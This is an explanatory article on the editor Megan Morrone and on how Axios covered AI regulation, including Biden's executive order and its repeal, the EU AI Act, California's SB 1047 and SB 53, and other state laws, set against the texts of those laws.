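# Megan Morrone and Axios's Coverage of AI Policy, Regulation and Legislation

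## Who is Megan Morrone, and which Axios policy coverage is Morrone's?

Megan Morrone is a technology journalist who was technology editor at the American news company Axios from September 2023 to September 2026. Axios publishes short news stories and email newsletters, including AI+, a weekday newsletter that covers artificial intelligence for a general business audience. Morrone's time there coincided with much of the early lawmaking on AI: President Biden's executive order and its repeal, the European Union's AI Act, a fight over a safety bill in California, and a longer fight in Washington over whether states should have AI laws.

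Morrone is credited in many AI+ issues from those years but on very few policy stories. Her colleagues, especially Ashley Gold, Maria Curi and Ina Fried, did much of the reporting.

### Career

Morrone started at Microsoft, where she edited web content on security and privacy, according to The Org's *Megan Morrone*. She later produced and hosted podcasts at TWiT, the network behind *This Week in Tech*. She also ran Debugger, a publication about gadgets and consumer technology that the publishing platform Medium launched in 2020. From June 2021 to November 2022, she was a senior editor at the technology news site Protocol, where she launched a workplace section and managed six reporters.

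Morrone then did contract work for Morning Brew, a publisher of business newsletters, as interim editor of HR Brew and a writer for IT Brew. The stories on IT Brew's *Megan Morrone* page are about cloud bills, weak passwords, phishing drills and cheating on coding tests, and none of the headlines is about a law or a regulator. Axios has described her as a "tech, business, and politics journalist", but most of her work before Axios was on technology and business.

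On September 7, 2023, the trade site Talking Biz News announced that Axios had hired Megan Morrone as tech editor, starting the following week (Roush, 2023, *Axios hires Morrone as tech editor*). By 2026, she managed the technology team, led AI coverage and edited the daily AI newsletter, according to *CNBC hires Morrone from Axios as tech editor* (Roush, 2026). Scott Rosenberg was the more senior technology editor, and he oversees technology coverage in both Silicon Valley and Washington, according to Axios' *Scott Rosenberg* page. CNBC hired Morrone as its technology editor, based in San Francisco, from September 28, 2026.

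### What a byline shows, and what an editing credit shows

A newsletter reporter finds a story, talks to the people in it and writes a draft. The editor decides whether the story runs, how high up and at what length. She cuts the draft, asks for whatever is missing (a reply from the company, the date of the next vote) and often rewrites the headline and opening. A copy editor usually checks grammar and house style last. Editors often do all of this for stories whose arguments they think are wrong. We can infer from Morrone's editing credit that she took some responsibility for the text being accurate and fit to publish, but very little about whether she agreed with anyone in it.

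For example, the AI+ issue of June 26, 2024, led with California's safety bill SB 1047. At the end of the issue, Axios (2024) thanked Morrone and Rosenberg for editing and Caitlin Wolper for copy editing. Axios also published the lead item on its website, almost word for word, as *California's AI safety squeeze* (2024). The web version has a different headline, gives the day a state senator spoke as "Tuesday" instead of "yesterday," and has two more words in one clause. The heavier editing presumably happened before either version existed. Because three people worked on the issue, even these small changes can't be attributed to Morrone.

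The same issue had an item about the U.S. Digital Service, a federal agency that advises the rest of the government on technology. A version had run first on Axios Pro, the company's paid service, so it had probably been edited before it reached AI+. Under the label "Our thought bubble", which Axios uses for its own short comments, the item says that AI could make it less frustrating to get government services online. Readers can't tell from the issue whose view this was. Axios sometimes names the reporter, as when Rosenberg (2025) ran a comment under "Ryan's thought bubble" in the July 3, 2025, issue of *Axios AI+*.

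Rosenberg opened that July issue by telling readers that Megan was "taking a few days off too", so they had only him as a guide. This suggests that Morrone sometimes hosted the newsletter when its regular writers were away. A host writes the greeting and perhaps some of the items, so on some days she probably did more than edit AI+.

A byline is better evidence, but it is still limited. Axios has no opinion section. Its chief executive, VandeHei (2025), wrote in *Axios Finish Line* that Axios asks everyone who works there not to express political leanings in public and aims to cover every subject "clinically and unemotionally, like a doctor". A signed Axios story therefore shows what its author found out and whom she chose to quote, but it is a poor guide to whether she supports a bill.

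Two signed stories are confirmed. Axios lists both on its author page, Axios' *Megan Morrone*:

- March 26, 2026: "AI optimism collides with public fear"
- April 2, 2026: "AI meets egg freezing"

Of Morrone's two "featured" stories on Axios, only the March one is about policy. It is a report from an Axios conference in Washington, published as *AI optimism collides with public fear* (2026). Because the two are only "featured" stories, she may well have bylines on others. So far, "Morrone reported" is accurate for one policy story. Where an issue's credits name her, it is accurate to say she edited it, and the rest is Axios coverage.

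### The newsletters that carried the policy news

AI+ began as Login, a general technology newsletter that Ina Fried started on March 13, 2017. Axios (2023) announced on July 14, 2023, that Login would become AI+ the following Monday, two months before Morrone arrived. Axios said it made the switch because AI promised changes on the scale of the smartphone or the internet. The planned regular features included "Flash Point", about what happens when AI runs up against political, social and economic forces. Fried initially wrote AI+ with Ryan Heath. Axios' *Ina Fried* page still lists her as the newsletter's author and as chief technology correspondent.

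Policy was only part of AI+, and on some days a small part, so the newsletter was not enough for readers who wanted to follow a bill from committee to committee. Morrone was the sole credited editor of the April 29, 2026 issue, in which Axios (2026) led with a $500 million biology program and then covered OpenAI's revenue, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and a deal with Amazon. The government news was a notice at the top about White House guidance on Anthropic's models and a couple of lines in a list of links near the bottom. The issue also had a joke at the end about South Africa, which had withdrawn a draft AI policy that appeared to contain AI hallucinations.

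Axios sold a policy newsletter called Pro Policy until August 28, 2025, when it published the last issue and told readers that its policy reporters would now write for its free newsletters (Axios, 2025). On September 12, Gold and Curi (2025) launched *Axios AI+ Government*, a free weekly newsletter on AI policy. They promised to cover government purchasing, jobs, privacy, antitrust, national security, the contest between Washington and the states, and the lessons of Europe's rules. The first issue was 1,720 words long, nearly twice the length of the AI+ issue from June 2024.

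Mackenzie Weinger and David Nather edited the final Pro Policy and the first AI+ Government. Weinger alone edited the last AI+ Government, which Axios (2026) published on September 25, 2026, with a note directing readers to AI+ for policy news throughout the week. The credits for those three issues don't include Morrone. Weinger's name also appears on more policy stories than Morrone's, and Axios' *Mackenzie Weinger* page lists four on AI policy from March 2026 alone. Curi and Gold were already among the named reporters of AI+ that spring, and Axios' *Maria Curi* page describes Curi as a tech policy reporter.

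AI+ Government closed on a Friday, and Morrone started at CNBC the following Monday, so she no longer edits AI+, the newsletter that took over the weekly's subject. On October 2, a week after the closure, Fried and Mills (2026) led the newsletter, in *AI's rebellion phase*, with a story by Curi on how researchers inside the AI companies influence policy. Madison Mills is still one of the newsletter's writers, and Allen (2026) called her its co-author on November 24 in *AI employees sound alarm*. Who edits it now is unconfirmed.

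### Smart Brevity

Nearly everything Axios publishes follows a house format called Smart Brevity. Axios HQ, a software company that split off from Axios in 2022 and sells a writing tool to other organizations, gives the rules in *Smart Brevity 101*. The writer opens with one sentence giving the most important detail, then tells readers why it is relevant to them. Headlines stay under 60 characters, paragraphs are short, sentences follow subject-verb-object order, and the writer stops as soon as possible. New staff learn the format in a "boot camp", which lasted two hours according to Granger (2022) in *How Axios is reinventing text journalism with smart brevity*. VandeHei wrote that every new writer and editor goes through it, so Morrone presumably did too.

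The most visible part of the format is the bold phrase that opens a paragraph. Axios calls these phrases "Axioms", and Axios HQ's *Axioms cut read time and boost comprehension* lists a starter set of eleven.

| Label | What the writer has to supply |
|---|---|
| What's new | The single most important detail, in a sentence |
| Why it matters | The context that tells readers how the news affects them |
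| The big picture | The wider or growing trend behind the event |
| By the numbers | The figures that make the story clearer |
| How it works | The steps of a process |
| Between the lines | Analysis, or a point the plain facts don't make obvious |
| Yes, but | A qualification or a counterargument |
| What to watch | Ways the situation might develop |
| What's next | The next step, such as a hearing or a vote |
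| The bottom line | A clear closing point |
| Go deeper | A link to further reading |

Policy stories need a few more labels. "Driving the news" introduces the event that prompted the story, and "Catch up quick" gives the background. "What they're saying" introduces quotations. "Zoom in" and "Zoom out" move to a detail or to the wider setting. "The other side" introduces a view opposed to the one just given. In the June 2024 item, Axios quoted critics of the California bill and then used this label for the senator who wrote it.

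"Why it matters" is the best known of these. The Fine Print's *TLDR Axios wants to change the way the world writes* describes a sales demonstration in which Axios HQ told clients to picture the reader and ask why that person should care. In a story about a bill, that question usually leads the writer to focus on consequences rather than procedure. The label is optional, and the June 2024 lead item has no "Why it matters" and goes straight to "The big picture". Its email headline is 61 characters long, one or two over the limit.

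That item takes up about 560 of the issue's 919 words. In it, Axios gives the positions of both camps, four provisions of the bill in one bullet point each, several quotations, three underlying questions and the next committee stage. From an item this short, a reader can learn who is fighting, over what, and when the next decision comes, but not much about a bill's wording, which is often what the lawyers and lobbyists are fighting about.

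Axios's own research found that people spend an average of 26 seconds on an article, according to Granger. Axios estimated that the 919-word June issue would take 3.5 minutes to read, and at that speed a reader gets through about 114 words in 26 seconds. In the lead item, that covers the opening, "The big picture" and one quotation from the bill's author. The explanation of what the bill would do begins in the next paragraph. This estimate is rough, because the average includes people who glance and leave, and newsletter subscribers may be more patient. Still, it suggests that the order of the labeled sections matters a good deal, and that many readers will have learned about the dispute over the bill but not its provisions.

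Axios HQ says texts in the format are about 50% shorter "with all the same important substance". A New Republic reviewer of the book *Smart Brevity* was unconvinced, and found very little in it on how to keep depth or nuance while cutting. The objection has some force for coverage of legislation, because an exception or a definition can decide whom a law covers. A writer can keep such a detail in a short item only by cutting something else, and the format's rules offer little help in choosing what to cut.

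### Four terms from the policy stories

In items this short, Axios tends to explain a legal term in a few words or not at all. In the July 2025 issue that Rosenberg hosted, Axios explained a proposed moratorium with the phrase "10-year ban" and left "preempt" unexplained. Four terms come up repeatedly.

An *executive order* is a directive from the US president to federal agencies. It takes effect without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. *Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. A *moratorium* is a temporary halt. In the US debate over AI, it means a proposed ban, for a fixed number of years, on states making or enforcing AI laws. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable and expensive AI models of its time. Lawmakers need a measurable definition, so they often define it by the cost of training or the computing power used.

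## How did Axios explain Biden's AI order, its repeal and the EU AI Act?

Axios explained President Biden's executive order on AI in the lead items of two AI+ issues, on October 30 and November 1, 2023, about seven weeks after Morrone joined. Maria Curi and Ashley Gold reported the first item, and Ryan Heath reported the second. Morrone and Scott Rosenberg edited both issues. They also edited the issues that covered the order's repeal in January 2025, in which the items on the repeal have no bylines. Morrone has little connection to this coverage beyond those editing credits.

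### What readers learned about the order

Curi and Gold wrote before Biden signed the order, so they relied on a White House fact sheet and a senior official. They reported in the October 30 issue that companies building models with serious risks to public health, the economy or national security would have to notify the government when training them. Before releasing a model, the companies would also have to share the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. The official said these requirements would apply only to future models above a certain level of computing power.

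The web version, Axios' *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data*, also reported that companies usually keep such test results private. The newsletter's "Why it matters" line gave only the White House's promise that the order would push companies and agencies toward responsible AI.

Heath's item in the November 1 issue, two days after the signing, was more skeptical. Axios called Biden's approach "more carrot than stick". The order had no licensing system, no bans on the riskiest uses, and no requirement to disclose training data or model size. It was unclear what the government could do if a company's test results were bad. Heath also warned that a later administration could reverse the order.

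The web version, Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order*, said that tech companies could live with the framework and that Biden's opponents might challenge it in court. The newsletter left out both points.

### How the stories compare with the order

Axios got the main points right. Under section 4.2 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), developers of the most powerful models had to give the government information about:

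- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attackers
- who owned and held each model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, and any steps they had taken to make the model safer

The section did not require a license, permission to release a model or disclosure of training data.

To reach companies as well as federal agencies, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. Axios named the law in both items but didn't explain it.

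Biden told the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters the rule covered. Until it did, the Biden administration set these thresholds:

- for most models, more than 10^26 operations (basic calculations) during training
- for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations
- for a cluster of machines with fast connections in one data center, a maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second

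A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations.

Axios gave only the threshold of 10^26 operations and reported that, according to experts, it would exclude nearly all the AI services then available. It left out the threshold for biology models, which was a thousand times lower, and the rule covering anyone who owned a large enough computing cluster, whether or not they trained a model. These omissions mattered little to most business readers, but a biotech company or data center operator could have read Axios and wrongly concluded that the order didn't affect it.

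Both items also omitted that Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. He did this under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

Axios's description of testing was a more serious problem. Heath called "testing requirements" the most stringent part of the order and wrote that tests had to be "robust, reliable, repeatable and standardized". Those words come from section 2, a statement of principles for federal agencies. Section 4.2 required companies to *report* test results. Until the government issued testing guidance, they had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on dangers such as biological weapons. On a plain reading, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. Curi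 and Gold's headline, which said the order would make firms "share some test data", was more accurate.

Axios was also too definite about timing. Curi and Gold wrote that companies would share results before making a model public, which was reasonable given what the White House had told them. But section 4.2 of the order required companies to report "on an ongoing basis" and set no deadline before release. In the November 1 issue, Heath wrote that companies would provide updates before and after deployment, while the next item, by Sam Sabin, said they would submit all results for government review before release. Editors could have caught that difference. A reader of Sabin's item might well have thought that the government could delay a launch.

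Heath was right that Biden had left agencies to work out the details. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What’s in Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, go through the order section by section, and much of it consists of assignments like these:

| Agency | Task | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Require reports from developers and owners of large clusters | 90 |
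| Treasury Department | Publish advice for financial institutions on AI and cybersecurity | 150 |
| Department of Homeland Security | Evaluate how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 180 |
| Commerce Department | Report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content | 240 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | Write guidelines for red-team tests | 270 |

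Heath predicted that, unless Congress acted, the order would probably be "the only AI law of the land" in the US for a long time. The order lasted less than 15 months, and state lawmakers were soon writing their own bills, including California's SB 1047.

### The repeal

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it in one line of a list of 78 orders and memoranda.

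Axios told AI+ readers almost as little about the repeal. On January 21, it led the newsletter with the price of office chatbots and followed with a reprieve for TikTok. In a list of links near the end, it reported in two short sentences that Trump had revoked the order and had not yet offered a replacement.

Axios Pro ran a much fuller story that day, with two arguments that the free newsletter left out. Axios (2025) explained that agencies had already carried out much of Biden's order and that the future of their work was now uncertain. The venture capital firm a16z had objected that the computing threshold would make it hard for small companies to compete with large ones. The worry was mostly about the future, since nearly every AI service in 2023 fell below the threshold. On the other side, Alondra Nelson, who helped write Biden's order, called a repeal without a replacement "self-defeating".

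The next day, AI+ led with an item about what Trump's return meant for the tech industry, which briefly covered the repeal. Axios wrote that Trump had given no sign of seeing an important role for government in regulating AI, beyond making sure that conservative voices weren't limited. The item ended by claiming that "team Trump" saw cyberpunk dystopias as blueprints, which is far from the clinical tone Axios says it aims for.

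On January 23, Trump signed his own order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes it as short in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*. According to *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2025), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, Trump told three senior advisers to review what the Biden administration had done.

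AI+ covered the new order in its second item on January 24. Axios reported that officials had 180 days to write an AI "action plan" and that the White House budget office had 60 days to revise its AI memos. In the most useful part, a closing note headed "Our thought bubble", Axios explained that much of Biden's order was already in place but that developers no longer had to share safety test results with the government. Trump had ordered a study of what to do next and had not yet chosen a policy. This was the first time AI+ had explained what the repeal changed, four days after it happened. Trump promoted the finished plan in a speech on July 23, which Axios (2025) covered in a Pro Policy issue that Morrone did not edit.

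Trump could undo the order in a day because Biden had issued it without a vote in Congress. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, explains that Biden relied on his executive powers because Congress couldn't agree on a law. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, according to the trade site MeriTalk.

Guidance that agencies had already written under Biden's order did not disappear immediately when it was repealed, and Trump told two White House officials to review it. The laws Biden had relied on also remained. In a March 2025 letter, included in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump told Congress that a national emergency over cyberattacks was still in effect. President Obama had declared that emergency in 2015, and Biden had used it for his cloud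 rules. Axios reported that Trump used an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. A later president could revoke that order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

### The EU AI Act

In the November 1, 2023 issue, Heath wrote that Biden's order might put the US ahead of the European Union in "the race to regulate AI", because the EU's planned AI Act, though it would include fines, wouldn't take effect until 2025. This was a fair comparison of speed but not of strength, since the EU was passing a law that no single leader could revoke. Trump revoked Biden's order 13 days before the first of the EU's rules began to apply.

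EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on December 8, 2023. The law sorts uses of AI by risk, as the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU’s AI Act* explains. It bans uses with "unacceptable risk", requires safeguards and oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves most other uses unrestricted.

In an Axios column on the industry's reaction, Ashley Gold drew on Heath's reporting to list the EU AI Act's main rules. According to Axios (2023), the EU would ban "social scoring", bulk scraping of facial images and most emotion recognition at work and in schools. Developers of foundation models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, would have to publish summaries of their training data. Companies that broke the rules could be fined 1.5% to 7% of global sales.

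Axios left out the fixed amount in the AI Act's maximum fine, which is €35 million or 7% of global revenue, whichever is higher, according to WilmerHale's *The European Parliament Adopts the AI Act* (2024). For a company with revenue of €300 million, 7% is €21 million, so the maximum fine is €35 million.

The final Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". Under Article 53, their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish the training-data summary. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's main threshold.

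| | Biden's order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Directive from one president | Law passed by the European Parliament and member states |
| Main computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Testing of the most powerful models | Developers report results | Developers must test and report serious incidents |
| Training data | No duty to disclose | Public summary |
| Banned uses | None | Social scoring and several others |

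Axios was less reliable on dates. *There's a big catch in the EU's landmark new AI law* (2023) said Europe was in a "legal void until 2025", during which the EU would urge companies to follow the rules voluntarily. The point about voluntary compliance was useful to business readers, but "void" was too strong because the EU's privacy law already applied to AI companies.

The rules would also take effect at different times. The consultancy Edelman Global Advisory expected the bans to start six months after formal adoption, the rules for foundation models after a year and the rest after two years. Axios added some of this detail a week after its first story, when *EU isn't done with its AI Act yet* (2023) reported that the final text wouldn't be ready until early February and that some rules might not apply until 2027.

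The European Parliament approved the Act on March 13, 2024, by 523 votes to 46 (Meyer, 2024, *Here’s what’s in the EU AI Act, which just got approved*). Under Article 113, the bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so the original Act and Axios's 2023 stories are not reliable sources for when those rules begin.

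## How did Axios explain California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed?

SB 1047 was a California bill meant to reduce the risk that very powerful AI models would cause a catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Axios followed the bill in three main stories. Kia Kokalitcheva reported the first, which led the June 26 issue of AI+ that Morrone co-edited. The second, *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world*, ran on August 28, and its reporter is unconfirmed. Ina Fried contributed to the third, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, from September 30, but its lead author is also unconfirmed. Morrone has no known role in the second or third.

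### What the bill required in June

The state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, according to Bustamante's *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then rewrote parts of the bill in June. Its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), includes the amended text and letters from both sides.

The bill covered a new model only if the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. Biden's order had the same main computing threshold but no cost test. According to the committee, the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as much computing power. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

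Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
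- the same level of harm from an AI model that commits serious crimes on its own
- other harms of comparable severity

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess its dangers and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer couldn't release it.

The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. The maximum penalty would be 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A new Frontier Model Division would review developers' certificates, issue guidance and accredit outside auditors. From 2027 it could also change the computing threshold, but not the $100 million cost threshold.

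### The June story

Axios opened by describing a fight between leaders of "the state's hottest industry" and many state lawmakers. Under "The big picture", it gave each side one sentence. Supporters thought California shouldn't wait for Washington, and opponents thought the rules would stifle innovation.

Wiener was the only person Axios quoted by name. It used his words for the first quotation, the reply to his critics under "The other side", and a passage on Congress's failure to act under "The intrigue". Axios quoted almost 90 words from him and 24 from his opponents. Those 24 came from a letter by the startup investor Y Combinator on behalf of around 140 founders, who warned that the bill could "gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". Axios probably quoted Wiener more because he had spoken at a San Francisco conference the day before.

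Axios also named two famous AI researchers who supported the bill, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and none who opposed it. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with both men, opposed it, as did Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li. A reader could easily have concluded that AI experts supported the bill and businesspeople opposed it.

The explanation of the bill came under "Catch up quick". It was broadly right but loose on several points:

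| Axios's description | The June bill |
|---|---|
| Developers must "certify their products' safety" | Developers certify that they have complied with the bill |
| A "very high threshold" for the computing power and money used to train and operate a model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million, for training alone |
| Developers must be able to shut down an advanced AI "at any time" | Developers must be able to shut down the models and copies they control |
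| The new division would "determine and enforce" safety standards | The division issues guidance, and the attorney general enforces the law |

The shutdown rule mattered most to people who work on open-source AI. Once a developer lets the public download a model, it can't switch off the copies on other people's computers. If the rule had covered those copies, nobody could have legally released a covered model for public download. The committee had just narrowed the definition to address this. Axios reported critics' fears for open-source development without explaining them.

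Axios also left out the bill's whistleblower protections and its strongest rule, a ban on releasing dangerous models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said in Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) that in 2022 Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He believed that if SB 1047 had been in force, either this wouldn't have happened or an employee, protected by the bill, would have reported it promptly.

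Wiener complained of misinformation about "developers going to jail", but Axios didn't explain where the idea came from. The bill would have required developers to sign their certificates under penalty of perjury, so lying in one could have been a crime. Y Combinator had gone much further, promoting the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* rejects this, because perjury in California requires someone to state as true what they know is false. Wiener was right to call Y Combinator's version misinformation, but the bill did contain a criminal penalty.

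He also said the threshold was for models that "frankly don't exist and won't soon". Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored his bill, had written to the committee that such models "are anticipated to emerge soon". The committee included the letter in its analysis for a hearing eight days before the Axios story.

### The three questions

Under "Between the lines", Axios named three questions that divided the camps: whether AI can become dangerous to humanity, whether to regulate a technology or only its uses, and whether regulation inherently stifles innovation.

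The question of whether to regulate the technology or its uses was the most helpful to readers, since Newsom cited that issue as his reason for vetoing the bill three months later. The California Chamber of Commerce had already told the committee that the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". Under a law based on uses, medical software might face strict rules and a recipe chatbot almost none, even if both ran on the same model. The committee took the opposite view: the bill assumed that models above a certain size were inherently risky.

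The bill covered harms far short of human extinction. A cyberattack that did $500 million of damage counted as a critical harm, so someone who found extinction far-fetched could still have supported the bill. Some supporters did fear extinction, and the committee quoted a letter from AI company employees that mentioned it.

The question about innovation was too broad, because few of the bill's opponents needed to believe that all regulation stifles innovation. The founders objected to this bill "as it stands", and the Chamber of Commerce objected to vague requirements and to liability for other people's misuse. Kohler and Klaus (2024) argue in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that both camps generally wanted innovation and safety, but disagreed about how likely and how soon the harms were.

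Axios's list also lacks a question that mattered a great deal to companies: who is responsible when someone modifies or misuses another company's model?

### The August amendments

Wiener amended the bill heavily on August 15, partly in response to the AI company Anthropic. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the amended text. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's co-sponsors, explains the changes in his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

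| | June version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | Perjury, for false certificates | None |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Civil penalties for breaking the safety rules | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Frontier Model Division | Created | Dropped, with its main duties moved to an existing agency |
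| Safety plans | Sent to the division | Published, with some redactions |
| Outside audits | Required from 2028 | Required every year from 2026 |

Under "reasonable assurance", a developer's plan had to give good grounds for thinking that the model would be safe enough. "Reasonable care" applies to the developer's conduct rather than the result, and requires the precautions a reasonable person would take. Axios's description of reasonable care as "a lower standard" is fair. Kohler and Klaus add that developers already owed this duty under ordinary negligence law, so the bill would mostly have spelled out how to meet it.

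Axios was slightly wrong about penalties. It reported that the attorney general could no longer seek them "until after a harm has occurred", but the attorney general could also seek them for an imminent threat, and could still ask a court to order a developer to stop.

Every change Axios listed made the bill easier on the industry. Axios left out the audits and the new duty to publish safety plans. It also left out the main thresholds, so the only dollar figure in the story is the $10 million limit for fine-tuning. A reader could have mistaken that for the size of company the bill targeted.

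Axios quoted the two sides more evenly than in June. Among supporters, it quoted Wiener, Elon Musk and Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, and it reported Anthropic's cautious support. OpenAI, San Francisco's mayor and several members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. Another member, Zoe Lofgren, had told Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

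Axios was also the first to see a letter in which the tech coalition Chamber of Progress and groups including NetChoice and TechFreedom urged Newsom to veto the bill, which they called "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" even after the amendments.

Axios questioned Musk's motives, noting that he had called for a six-month pause in AI development while building his own AI. It didn't mention that Klein's institute had published the letter calling for that pause.

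### Who is liable for a fine-tuned model?

Axios corrected its August story on who would be liable for fine-tuned models under SB 1047. According to the corrected story, anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an existing model would not count as a "developer", and any liability would rest with the model's original developer. Axios described this as a rule for open-source developers, but it applied to everyone.

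If a startup spent $4 million fine-tuning a covered model that cost another company more than $100 million to train, it would have no safety duties under SB 1047 because it spent less than the bill's $10 million limit. If someone then used the startup's version to attack a power grid and caused $600 million of damage, the attorney general could seek the bill's penalties only from the original developer.

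The original developer wouldn't automatically have to pay. The attorney general would have to show that the developer broke the bill's rules, for example by failing to take reasonable care, and that its model caused or "materially enabled" the harm. According to Calvin, a developer would not be liable if the attacker could have done the same thing just as easily without the developer's model. The bill also left other laws in place, so victims could still sue the startup for negligence.

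The amended text is messier than Axios's summary. The bill gave developers duties over "derivatives" of their models, but its definition listed fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. This looks like a drafting mistake. A literal reading could have let the original developer argue that it had no duties over the version the startup fine-tuned for $4 million, though it would still have had duties over its own model.

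The $10 million rule addresses part of the founders' complaint, that startups would have to follow the bill themselves. This startup would probably have been exempt under the June version too. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then $4 million buys 4 × 10^24, less than a seventh of the June threshold for fine-tuning. But the June version would have let the Frontier Model Division lower that threshold from 2027, while the August version let no agency change the $10 million limit.

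The founders had a better argument about the models they build on. A company that might be liable for what strangers do with its model has a reason not to let them download it. The bill also voided contracts that shifted this liability to users, so developers couldn't have protected themselves through their license terms. Startups that relied on free models could have been hurt even though the bill gave them no duties. It's hard to say how many developers would have withheld their models.

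### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, the day of Axios's second story. Ghaffary (2024) reported a vote of 41 to 9 that evening, but the final count was 48 to 16. The Senate then approved the amended bill 30 to 9.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. Axios quoted his main reason, that the bill ignored whether anyone was using an AI system "in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems. The duties did depend on a model's size, but they applied to the company that trained the model, and a customer who used it to build a recipe chatbot would have had none.

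Axios left out another of Newsom's objections, that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. It also left out how much he agreed with Wiener. Newsom wrote in his veto message, quoted in thezvi's *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Axios quoted a milder part of that statement, in which Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity".

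Axios quoted opposing views of who benefited from Newsom's veto. Pelosi thanked him for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, "not big tech", while the nonprofit Accountable Tech called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". The bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. None of the three stories includes that figure, which would have helped readers judge between the two views.

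Newsom said he would develop new safeguards with experts including Fei-Fei Li. Axios called her the "godmother of AI" but didn't mention that she had publicly opposed SB 1047 in August.

### SB 53 and the other states

The Governor of California (2025) announced the experts' report on June 17, 2025. By then Wiener had a new bill, SB 53, which Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called "watered-down". SB 53 dropped much of SB 1047's approach to liability. It requires developers of frontier models to publish assessments of catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and it gives whistleblowers legal protection.

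Lawmakers passed SB 53 on September 13, 2025. *California AI bill inches closer to the finish line* (2025), an Axios article whose reporter is unconfirmed, covered the bill on September 26, while it awaited Newsom's decision. Newsom signed it three days later, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In September 2026 he also signed two bills that set up a framework for independent audits of AI, another subject SB 1047 had covered.

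New York was the second state to pass a law on frontier models. An earlier version of the state's RAISE Act required developers to report some incidents that hadn't yet hurt anyone, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it to be more like California's law. It is unconfirmed whether Illinois has a similar law in force.

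Colorado's 2024 law regulates how companies use AI in important decisions, such as whom to hire or insure. It aims to prevent discrimination and was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. In the May 8, 2026, issue of Axios's AI+ Government, which David Nather edited, John Frank of Axios Denver reported that lawmakers planned to replace the law with rules "designed to appease the tech industry". Starting on January 1, 2027, the new rules would require companies to tell consumers when they use AI in such decisions and let consumers correct wrong personal data. Whether the replacement became law is unconfirmed.

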